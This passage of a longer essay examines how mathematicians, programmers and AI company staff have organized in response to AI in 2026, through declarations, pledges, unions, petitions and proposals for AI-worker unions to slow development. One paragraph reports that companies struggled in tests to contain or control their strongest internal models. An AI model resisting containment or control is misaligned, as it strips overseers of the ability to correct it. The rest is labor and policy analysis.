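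Fear of AI could make programmers want a license, but it would not make one easier to get. Millions of people already write code without a license, and any licensing law would have to exempt them or put them out of work. Employers would oppose the law and could buy their code elsewhere. Even engineers who do have licenses can't count on other professions for support. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), written by a committee of lawyers, backs S7263 but urges legislators to start with professions that affect health, safety or constitutional rights, which would presumably include law. It cites engineering and architecture as examples of the bill's excessive breadth.

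A narrower rule is more plausible. A state could require a licensed engineer to approve the software in medical devices or power stations, where a failure can kill people. That would create some secure jobs and might catch dangerous mistakes, but it would not help the much larger number of programmers who build websites and business software.

Mathematicians have an even weaker case for a license. A false theorem rarely injures anyone directly, and where a computer can check a proof, a human signature adds little assurance. Universities and journals could still reserve posts, prizes or authorship for people without legislation, but those rules would last only as long as the institutions wanted to keep them.

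## Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians have no license to defend and no union of their own, but they have prestige, and those with tenure have unusually secure jobs. Their main work is proving theorems, and in 2026 AI began to settle problems they had failed to solve for decades. Their response is the clearest test so far of what a high-status technical profession does when a machine can do its main work.

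In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett writes that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding claim in algebra, in July with an equation short enough for a tweet. A few months earlier, Howlett adds, such a result could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job. On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven "Millennium Prize" problems that mathematicians consider the hardest in their field. On October 6 it published results on 372 more problems.

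### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians began organizing before any of these results. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others from ten countries met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. A group of 16, among them Jarod Alper and Michael Barany, then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which they published on June 2, 2026. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the drafters, told Leiden University (2026) that they started from different points of view but agreed on the main points. The International Mathematical Union, the field's leading international body, endorsed the text. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reported more than 130 signatories at publication, and the number had reached 2,616 by June 19.

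The drafters asked individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for what they publish, and look for human sources that a model may have used without citation. They asked professional societies to insist on peer review, oppose training on papers without their authors' consent, and find legal help for researchers who work with companies. They asked governments to regulate the AI industry, strengthen authors' rights, and pay for public computing. They also asked companies that work with mathematicians to follow the profession's ordinary standards and let employees and contributors speak freely about company policy.

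The drafters knew that the last group had little reason to listen. They conceded that mathematicians have a recognized place in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions. They also acknowledged that companies were offering some mathematicians well-paid work while universities were short of money and academic jobs were insecure.

### The Fields medalists and Terence Tao

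Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a much angrier statement. Tao (2026) reproduced the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and explained that the signers had skipped the long consultation behind the Leiden Declaration because they thought the matter was urgent.

The medalists objected to AI companies racing to solve famous problems as a way of measuring their models. They argued that solving a problem had always been a sign that somebody understood something new, which other people could learn, simplify and eventually teach to students. When a company produces answers faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution no longer shows that somebody has understood something new. The medalists also complained that rushed announcements left out credit for earlier work. But they accepted that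 AI could help mathematicians and did not call for a ban on it.

More than 7,200 people had signed within five days, and nearly 8,000 within eleven. The most surprising signatory was probably Terence Tao, whom Quanta magazine had called an evangelist for AI in mathematics. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. In July he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created a "crisis" in the field's values and practices. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao wrote on his blog on September 9 about "that infamous advertisement." Tao complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

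Tao knew the technology well and had promoted it. By his own account, he changed his mind because of how the companies behaved. This suggests that familiarity with AI does not reliably keep technical professionals from turning against the people who sell it, though Tao is a single, very unusual case.

### Replies from other mathematicians and an economist

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) wrote that some mathematicians study ideas to solve problems, while others solve problems to understand ideas. He thought both attitudes were healthy and that the letter came close to calling the first one wrong. He also feared the profession would split into hostile camps. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free, early access to its models but had never paid him. A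 few days later he joined a group of mathematicians that asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, so his refusal to sign was not a defense of the industry.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works for Google DeepMind, went further in his reply, which appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. On this view, they can build on a formally checked AI proof in the same way. He added that finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific problem, and that nobody regrets being able to do it with a satellite receiver.

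Nguyen is right that mathematicians' standards of proof have changed before. The longitude example is less reassuring to a graduate student, because the public kept the benefit and stopped needing the experts.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose response appeared beside Nguyen's, agreed that understanding matters more than answers. But he thought it naive to complain that companies pursue commercial goals. He argued that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for how many papers they published, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. He wanted the medalists to use their influence to change how the profession hires and promotes.

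The economist Tyler Cowen, who views AI more favorably, reached a similar conclusion in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026). He disputed the medalists' claim that the outcome depends largely on the people who control the technology. If explaining AI proofs is so valuable, he wrote, mathematicians can reward the people who do it with status, pay and promotions. He also expected funding for mathematics to rise. Cowen is persuasive about status and promotions, which mathematicians largely control through hiring committees and journals, but less so about pay, because university administrators and governments decide how many mathematicians there are to promote.

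### The Association for Human Mathematics

Signing a declaration takes almost no effort, as did mailing a coupon to the musicians' Music Defense League in 1930. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which launched in the same week as the medalists' statement, asked for more than a signature. Its stated goal was to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies." Its founders began preparing it before the Navier–Stokes result.

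Members of the Association for Human Mathematics make the two public promises in its *Membership commitment*. They will not give commercial AI companies technical labor, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity, and they will not publish mathematical writing that an AI model generated. They can also join an "AI-free caucus," whose members promise not to use AI models in their research. On October 8, 2026, the association listed 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus.

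In late September, the association had about a tenth as many members as the medalists' declaration had signatures. Still, two-thirds of the members had chosen the strictest pledge, which can put a young researcher at a disadvantage against colleagues who use AI. The association has set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. It is the closest thing mathematicians have to an anti-AI constituency, but membership is free, so it has no dues to spend on a campaign. It also has nothing, in Olson's terms, to withhold from mathematicians who stay out.

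### The Advisory Group and the October release

In response to the medalists' declaration, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead created an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine unpaid members. On September 21, OpenAI announced in a post titled *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it would work with the group. In the same post, it disclosed that an internal model had solved more than 100 longstanding problems.

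One member, Martin Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that companies could ignore the group's advice and that their publicity departments would try to exploit whatever it said. He joined anyway, partly because refusing to talk would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites." In a comment below his post, Jerome Buzzi replied that a company interested in academic standards could easily have hired people who knew those standards, and that mathematicians would do better to organize among themselves.

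AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on September 29. The paper begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. Companies that already have results should release them promptly and in a form that people can study. They should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning and the cost for every result, and report how many similar problems the model failed to solve. They should also cite earlier work properly, have a computer check the proofs where possible, and deposit the papers somewhere that no AI company controls.

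A week later, OpenAI released its 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI also disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which partly meets the request to report failures. But it published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, and put the papers in its own online repository. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

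Many mathematicians were amazed. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes a profession split between excitement and alarm. Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that one of his favorite techniques had turned up in the solutions to two quite different problems, and he called those solutions "deeply creative."

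In the *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the communications group of the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship. The group accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

That accusation is partly fair. AGMAI had also asked companies to publish existing results as soon as possible, so the release alone did not defy the group. But OpenAI's count rose from "more than 100" on September 21 to 372 on October 6, which suggests that it kept testing problems on its private model after agreeing to take advice. Mathematicians obtained a consultation and perhaps a more orderly release, but OpenAI did not give up the practice they most objected to. The release may also have been orderly partly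 because hundreds of papers take time to prepare.

### The letter to the Royal Society

Another group of mathematicians raised concerns that went beyond mathematics. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking him to declare an AI "emergency." Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, reports that they expressed extreme concern about the pace of AI development and what it meant for humanity. AI executives had already warned of a 10% chance that the technology would cause human extinction within a decade. Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter.

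The signers cited evidence from their own field, where the leading models had gone in three months from the level of a strong student to solving open research questions. Mathematicians can judge how hard those questions were, which gives them a kind of authority on AI safety that a truck driver or an actor lacks. The Royal Society responded by holding a conference on mathematics and AI on October 29, which about 300 people attended at its London headquarters and another 700 attended online. Luckhurst doubts that this was the response the signers wanted.

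### What young mathematicians expect

Most of the famous signers have permanent jobs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed researchers who mostly do not. The three researchers, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the online survey from September 17 to October 8. They asked colleagues at other universities to forward it to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and through conference and workshop group chats. They received 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% of the respondents were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers.

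Of the 266 people who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said their probability of staying had fallen over the previous couple of months. This figure does not measure the size of the drop, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. The question did not mention AI, but it came right after one that did, so most people presumably had AI in mind.

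The sample is a bigger problem, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, and those who were most worried had the most reason to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn against blanket statements about what mathematicians believe. Almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI's October release, which may have changed some minds.

Most respondents use AI even though it worries them. The survey asked which research tasks they used AI for, and 227 people answered. Most of the 41 who did not answer use it minimally. Of the 181 who described how their subscription is paid for, 62% spend their own money and 12% have free access from an AI company. Some wrote that AI had made them much more productive. One respondent gets more done but is "much more pessimistic about the future," expecting AI to take over the remaining tasks within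 a year or two.

Another respondent would prefer never to use AI in mathematics but feels forced to keep up with colleagues who do, and would gladly follow a field-wide agreement on limits. Unions exist to solve this kind of collective action problem. Anyone who abstains risks publishing less than a rival for the same job, so many may use AI more than they want to. The association's AI-free caucus asks its members to accept that risk before enough others have joined to reduce it.

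A few respondents thought it parochial to worry about mathematics when AI might kill everyone, and one was considering a move into AI safety research. The survey doesn't report how common such views are, but they suggest that some threatened technical workers could support frontier AI safety rules because they fear catastrophe rather than the loss of their jobs.

### What mathematicians asked for

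The longest list of demands is in the Leiden Declaration, which has 23 recommendations under separate headings, besides its appeal to companies. Some fit more than one category, but by main subject they divide roughly like this:

| Main subject | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review, correctness and openness | 7 | Disclose the use of AI tools |
| Independence from AI companies | 5 | Support public research laboratories |
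| Expertise and public understanding | 5 | Explain AI results to the public |
| Attribution and authors' rights | 4 | Credit the human sources of a result |
| Ethics of applications | 1 | Withdraw from harmful work |
| Regulation of the AI industry | 1 | Increase public oversight |
| Protection of jobs | 0 | None |

Only two of the 23 recommendations clearly call for new law. One of the four on attribution is for governments to strengthen authors' legal rights. The other is the recommendation on regulation, which mentions military use, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage, but not the testing of dangerous models. The medalists made no specific legal demands, and AGMAI addressed its advice only to companies.

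Unlike dockworkers and train crews, none of these groups asked for a minimum number of mathematicians or a guarantee for those already employed. Tenured mathematicians do not need such a guarantee. Demanding jobs would also have weakened the groups' claim to be defending knowledge rather than their own interests. Many mathematicians also plainly care about the work itself, not just the salary.

AGMAI came closest to demanding jobs when it asked companies to pay for the human work of understanding AI proofs, through existing nonprofits that neither the companies nor AGMAI would control. As with the musicians' levy after 1948, the industry automating the work would pay an independent body to keep some people doing a version of it. But AGMAI has no equivalent of the musicians' recording ban to put pressure on the companies.

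Mathematicians have made few alliances outside their field. In Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden drafters, spoke of solidarity with other disciplines and institutions. The medalists described their situation as part of a wider threat to intellectual work. These statements could make it easier to form a coalition with writers or programmers, but they do not commit anyone to vote, lobby or strike together.

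### What mathematicians can withhold

AI companies need much less from mathematicians than film studios need from actors. They train models on published mathematics, and authors cannot take back papers that are already public. Companies still need people to choose problems and to confirm that a computer-checked theorem is the one mathematicians care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed this for the October proofs. But a company can hire a few experts for this work, and the association's 808 members, unlike Petrillo's musicians, are too small a part of their profession to prevent it.

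Mathematicians' approval may be worth more to AI companies than their labor. Companies solve famous problems partly to advertise their models, and this works because experts confirm that the problems were hard. Mathematicians cannot easily withhold this approval honestly. A mathematician who finds a proof brilliant can criticize how the company released it but cannot credibly call it trivial, and the press will probably give the admiration more attention than the criticism.

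Mathematicians have more influence over the institutions that employ them. They edit the journals, sit on hiring committees and decide what counts as good work. They could reward clear explanation over the number of theorems proved, as Doğan and Cowen recommend. Scientific American reports that editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can check, so journals need new rules anyway.

Changing what counts as good work would affect who gets a job, but not how many jobs there are. One survey respondent feared that administrators would compare 2,000 spent on AI for a professor with 40,000 a year for a postdoc. The October release makes that fear easier to understand. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the 372 results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. Even if all 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the total would have been $4 million, or about $11,000 per result.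 If the respondent meant dollars, that is little more than a quarter of the yearly cost of a postdoc.

That comparison omits that a postdoc also teaches, learns and may become a professor. Teaching is probably the strongest leverage mathematicians have, because universities need them to train engineers and scientists even if machines can prove theorems. Neither the Leiden drafters nor the Fields medalists proposed using that leverage.

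## Programmers and the staff of AI companies

Programmers far outnumber mathematicians, and most work for companies that would save money by employing fewer. They faced a similar threat in the early 2000s, when US companies began moving programming to India and other countries with lower wages. In 2002 the research firm Forrester predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would go abroad by 2015. Programmers complained loudly, but hardly any joined a union.

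### Offshoring and the Boeing strike

The programmers who did organize formed small groups. Contract workers at Microsoft founded WashTech in 1998, and it publicized leaked company documents about moving work overseas. Alliance@IBM tried to organize IBM's staff and gave up in 2016. Neither group seems to have had more than a few hundred dues-paying members. Other programmers lobbied against the H-1B visa, which lets companies bring in skilled workers from abroad. The annual limit fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year only because a temporary increase expired, and Congress soon added 20,000 places for people with advanced degrees from US universities.

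Most programmers could change jobs more easily than they could organize. Between 2000 and 2005, the number of people the government classed as computer programmers fell by about a quarter, but the number of software engineers rose by roughly as many. Someone who lost a job writing routine code could often find a better one designing systems. Students also avoided the field, and the Computing Research Association found that its member departments had half as many new computer science majors in fall 2006 as in fall 2000. The people who were still losing jobs worked for thousands of employers, almost none of which had a union.

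Boeing's engineers had belonged to a union, now called the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), since 1946. It behaved much like a professional association and had struck only once, for one day in 1993. In 1999 Boeing's machinists won a generous contract, and the company then offered the engineers less. On February 9, 2000, about 17,000 engineers and technicians walked out for 40 days. The company fell behind on deliveries, partly because it relied on some of the strikers to certify finished aircraft on the government's behalf. Boeing agreed to guaranteed raises and bonuses and dropped its proposed cuts to benefits.

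Boeing's engineers had much more reason than programmers to stay and fight. Few other employers near Seattle needed people who could design airliners, so it was hard to quit. The engineers already had a legal right to bargain, and they could compare their offer with what the machinists had just won. Their union, SPEEA, still represents engineers at Boeing, but its strike was over pay and respect, not automation, and the union could not stop Boeing from later moving thousands of engineering jobs to other states.

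### Programmers' position in 2026

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that technology companies laid off nearly 400,000 people between the start of 2025 and June 2026, more than 150,000 of them in 2026. In May 2026, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff. Many of the people laid off were not programmers, and AI was not the only cause. Companies had been cutting staff since interest rates rose in 2022, and an executive may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI rather than admit to having hired too many people.

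Students are leaving the field again. Undergraduate enrollment in US computer and information science programs fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programs lost 18% of their students and graduate programs 27%. Fewer graduates may give the remaining programmers more bargaining power, but it also means fewer young people with a stake in the occupation's future.

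Most programmers now use tools that threaten their jobs. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, although 46% distrusted their accuracy. Some have little choice about using them. Dan Freedman, a software engineer at Google for 14 years, told Bansal that managers want more work done and want it done with AI, which he thinks does not work well enough. He also misses a culture that valued careful engineering, so his complaint is about the craft as much as his job.

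Evidence on how much more programmers produce with AI is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a much smaller effect on finished products, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

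If code output rose by 180% and releases by 30%, a team that used to produce 100 units of code and 100 releases would now produce 280 units and 130 releases, with more than twice as much code in each release. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review it and make it work with everything else, so AI may leave programmers with more to do than the 180% figure suggests. The flat downloads are a worse sign for them. New York's compositors kept their jobs after 1897 because readers wanted thicker newspapers, and the download figures show little sign of a similar demand for more software.

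### Unions and petitions over jobs

Only 3.7% of US workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions, according to federal figures cited in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). The best-known technology union is the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU), whose members work for Google's parent company and its contractors. It went public in January 2021 with about 225 members and passed 700 within a week, as KQED's *New Google Union Triples in Size in First Week* reported. By 2023 it had about 1,400. The AWU is a minority union, so it speaks only for those who join, and Alphabet does not have to bargain with it. It has still negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors, according to an article on traeai.

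On July 16, 2026, the AWU delivered a petition for job security to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The 4,500 signers wanted guaranteed severance, the option to take it as extended paid leave, and an end to quotas for performance ratings, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The union also wants Google to seek volunteers before dismissing anyone, a mild form of attrition. Pichai did not meet the union's leaders, but *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (KQED, 2026) reports that the leaders described a productive conversation with the company. About 2% of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees signed the petition.

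About the same share of Meta's staff, more than 1,600 people, signed a petition in May after the company began recording employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI models. In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Laid-off workers at Oracle, who no longer had any work to withhold, got even less. More than 600 signed a letter asking for better severance, and the company replied that it would accept only individual letters. Bansal reports that they sent those too and nothing happened.

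Technical staff at the University of California have done much better. In May 2026 a majority of 2,100 programmers, analysts and other technical workers voted to join UPTE, a union for the university's professional and technical employees. The vote brought UPTE's technology unit to about 8,400 people, the largest of its kind in the country, according to Brumer (2026). NABET-CWA's *IT Workers Join UPTE-CWA, Form Largest Tech Union in the Country* lists the new members' main issues as layoff protections, wages and the governance of AI. UPTE credits the result to hundreds of volunteers who contacted colleagues online and visited remote workers at home.

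The university's staff resemble Boeing's engineers much more than they resemble Google's. They have one employer, which pays them no stock, and a union was already there. They could also see what that union, UPTE, had won for others. It fought for 17 months and struck four times for a contract that 98% of voting members approved, the Santa Barbara Independent (2025) reported. Max Belasco, an organizer who had taken a promotion that removed him from the union, said in Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026) that colleagues who stayed in it caught up with his pay within a year and paid less for health care. Fear of AI gave these workers another reason to join, but UPTE's contract probably persuaded them more.

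Few technology workers have a contract that mentions AI. An early exception covered about 300 video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed to notify their union when AI might affect members' work and to bargain over it on request. While Microsoft was seeking government approval to buy another game company, Activision Blizzard, it had given the testers unusual help by promising not to oppose union drives. Their parent union then supported the purchase. The union had leverage only during the merger review, when Microsoft wanted its support.

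### Objections to military and immigration work

Many technology workers have organized over how customers use their products rather than over their own jobs. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. They had less success as the job market weakened. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) describes employees' protests against their companies' work for US immigration authorities.

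These protests can lead people to unions. Emily Mazo, who studies technology workers at Columbia University, told Bansal that companies ignored or punished many of those who protested over social issues between 2014 and 2019. The protesters concluded that their employers did not share their goals, and some of them turned to organizing over working conditions. The Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer network that teaches workers how to organize, addresses both social issues and working conditions, but it is not a union and does not bargain with employers. Joshua Carroll, a Google product manager and one of its core organizers, became active because of the war in Gaza, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026).

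The most important current case is at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where staff in Britain object to military use of their technology by Israel and the United States. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The 98% vote to unionize was among CWU members at DeepMind, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, although some reports described it as a vote by DeepMind's workers. Google declined the request on May 20 and offered mediated talks. The unions found the talks useless and on November 12 asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The employees had not yet voted by the beginning of December.

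A union would represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people, and its supporters want the right to refuse work on projects they consider unethical. Even if they win the ballot, Google may not have to negotiate over that right. Steinhorn reports that the company thinks it would have to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Its argument is strong because British law requires an employer to bargain with a union recognized this way only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to more.

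The DeepMind campaign is weak evidence that technical workers are turning against AI, because an engineer who refuses to build targeting software may be happy for the same model to write code or discover drugs. Immigration is a clearer example of how much a movement's demands depend on the people it recruits. In the early 2000s, programmers' groups tried to keep out workers on visas, while the AWU now asks Google to protect them because a layoff can force them to leave the country.

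### Why most programmers have not organized

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine spent years trying to unionize technology companies and wrote a book about it, *Against Tech Oligarchy*. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), they explain that before 2022 programmers were so scarce that unhappy ones could leave, so employers used perks and freedom to keep them. When interest rates rose, companies cut spending and, in Tan's view, used layoffs to get rid of activists. Organizing fell to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025 but is now growing again, mostly over AI.

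Tan and Redwine think the usual union campaign is poorly suited to technology companies. Organizers normally recruit in secret until they have a majority and avoid open conflict until contract negotiations. But programmers often don't know which of their tasks their employer cannot do without. The New York Times Tech Guild, with more than 700 members, struck in the week of the 2024 election, and the paper's website kept working. Tan and Redwine want workers to start smaller fights over specific grievances much earlier, to find out where they have leverage.

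Their advice is sensible, but it may not produce the leverage they hope for. Well-built software runs for weeks without its programmers, and the employer can use that time to find replacements or try AI. But the Times and the guild agreed on a contract a month after the strike, so a strike that does not stop production can still cost the employer enough to matter. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from about 2023, was more sceptical. The commenter doubted that unions would become widespread at technology companies within five years, because many employees meet only on screens and companies can easily replace remote workers. The commenter also expected workers to lose leverage gradually as AI took over more of their tasks.

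Three years later, the sceptic's forecast looks mostly right for the large companies. Staff have signed petitions, but signing takes little commitment, and the 2% of Google's staff who signed include people who might never pay union dues. More programmers are interested in unions now that leaving is harder, which fits Hirschman's argument about exit, but their employers also need them less.

Owning stock also discourages many programmers from organizing. A programmer who keeps her job through a round of layoffs may see her shares rise because of the layoffs. One Meta worker in London told Bansal that, before this year's cuts and monitoring, colleagues had considered high pay a fair trade for the risk of being laid off. Experience also divides programmers. A senior engineer can become more valuable by directing several AI agents, while junior programmers whom the company no longer hires, like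 the young women who never became telephone operators, cannot join its staff in organizing.

If AI begins to replace experienced programmers too, this division will matter less, and their savings could pay for a long campaign. But they would still need something to withhold, which makes universities, hospitals and government offices more promising places to organize than Silicon Valley, because these employers can't easily move and many already have unions. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, demanded union recognition in July 2026 and want more say over AI, according to KQED's *Staff of San Francisco-Based Wikipedia Demand Union Recognition, Raise Concerns Over AI* (2026).

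### The people who build the models

Unlike most other programmers, researchers and engineers at AI companies build the AI itself, and many own shares in their companies. They also still have leverage. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's London researchers are so hard to replace that the laboratory has not laid anyone off in years. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, argues that models need constant maintenance and that no AI company could withstand a strike. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn want to unionize now, before companies can say that AI makes researchers replaceable too.

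A strike at one AI company could hurt more than the strike at the Times did. The company could still sell its existing models, but customers would soon leave for a rival with a better one, much as Decca's new songs hurt RCA Victor and Columbia.

AI company staff have used this power once. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had several reasons, including loyalty and anger at an unexplained decision, but the dispute also threatened an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The episode is good evidence that AI workers can force a company to reverse a decision, but not that they would do so for the sake of caution.

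Staff have since become more worried, at least in private. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on November 24, 2026, reports that many employees of both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. In tests, the companies have struggled to contain or control these models. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

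Axios does not say how many employees hold each view, and people who talk to reporters may be more alarmed than their colleagues. Still, these fears are about catastrophe, which makes them much closer to the aims of frontier AI safety rules than concerns about jobs or military contracts are. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that concern about existential risk might be enough to start a union movement in the United States, and that a few people at Anthropic were interested in organizing. The claim about Anthropic is secondhand, from someone at a rival company, and no union at Anthropic or OpenAI has gone public.

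Dissenting staff have so far made their clearest gains in freedom to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI released former employees from such agreements. Liguori revealed that DeepMind's contracts also banned criticism for life, and the company now intends to change them. Both cases depended on one person taking a large personal risk. A union could spread that risk by paying for lawyers and making it harder to fire people who speak up.

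### Could a union of AI workers slow development?

*Unions for AI safety?*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a more ambitious use of unions. It argues that because AI workers are hard to replace, a union covering several companies could demand slower development and strike if they refused. Each company might resist slowing down alone for fear of falling behind its rivals, but a union that bargained with all of them could stop work at every company at once, as the ILWU does when it closes every major West Coast port.

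The proposal depends on what AI workers want. One commenter who had spoken to people at the laboratories thought many researchers might want to go as fast as their managers or faster, because they enjoy the work, hope to change the world or own equity. A researcher who holds $4 million of stock and believes a year's pause would cut its value by a quarter would expect to lose $1 million, while sharing the reduction in risk with everyone on earth. Unions usually represent their members' interests, and another commenter expected a union of AI workers to favor aggressive commercialization, much as fossil fuel unions defend their industry.

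The post's defenders reply that the workers need not be more cautious than their managers, because a company that has to bargain with its staff has one more group that can object. They also note that unions have a long record of making work safer. But that record mostly concerns dangers to union members, such as falling cargo or runaway trains, and staff with influence can also push for speed. In November 2023 OpenAI's board acted as a check, and the staff overturned its decision. The defenders argue more convincingly that job security would make whistleblowing easier, which helps even if most members do not care about safety.

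Partial success could also be harmful. If only the most cautious company had a strong union, a strike there would help its less cautious rivals catch up. Safety-minded employees already tend to gather at companies they consider responsible, which leaves fewer of them to organize elsewhere. Managers could also stop hiring people who seemed likely to join a union. Even a union covering every US and British laboratory would have no members at the Chinese ones.

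The law is another obstacle. American companies must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to make, and a union can break the law by refusing to sign a contract until the company gives in on such a matter. Senior researchers who supervise others have no protected right to unionize. A company might therefore be able to legally fire workers who strike to stop a training run. Unions are more likely to win a right to refuse or report dangerous work than a pause, because such a right is easier to present as a working condition.

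The sceptical commenter suggested that AI workers instead form an association across companies, modeled on the atomic scientists who organized after the Second World War. The scientists did not negotiate contracts or strike, but they helped persuade Congress in 1946 to put atomic energy under civilian control. An association would not need majority support at any company, and its members would have expert knowledge that legislators lack. AI staff tried something similar in September 2024, when more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. He vetoed it three weeks later.

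## Do threatened workers turn against the technology? Surveys and elections

Most workers whose jobs AI threatens don't belong to a union, but they can vote, and they keep that power even after their employers stop needing them. To use their votes against AI, they would have to blame it for their troubles and find a party that promises to restrict it. Research on industrial robots suggests that automation can change how people vote even when they don't blame it and no party promises to restrict it.

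### Industrial robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which occupations someone with each voter's background would probably have had in that region before robots spread. They weighted each occupation by how easily machines could do it, then multiplied the result by how quickly the voter's country was adopting robots. They did not rely on current jobs because robots might already have pushed some people out of factory work. A former welder who now drives a delivery van, for example, would wrongly look safe from robots.

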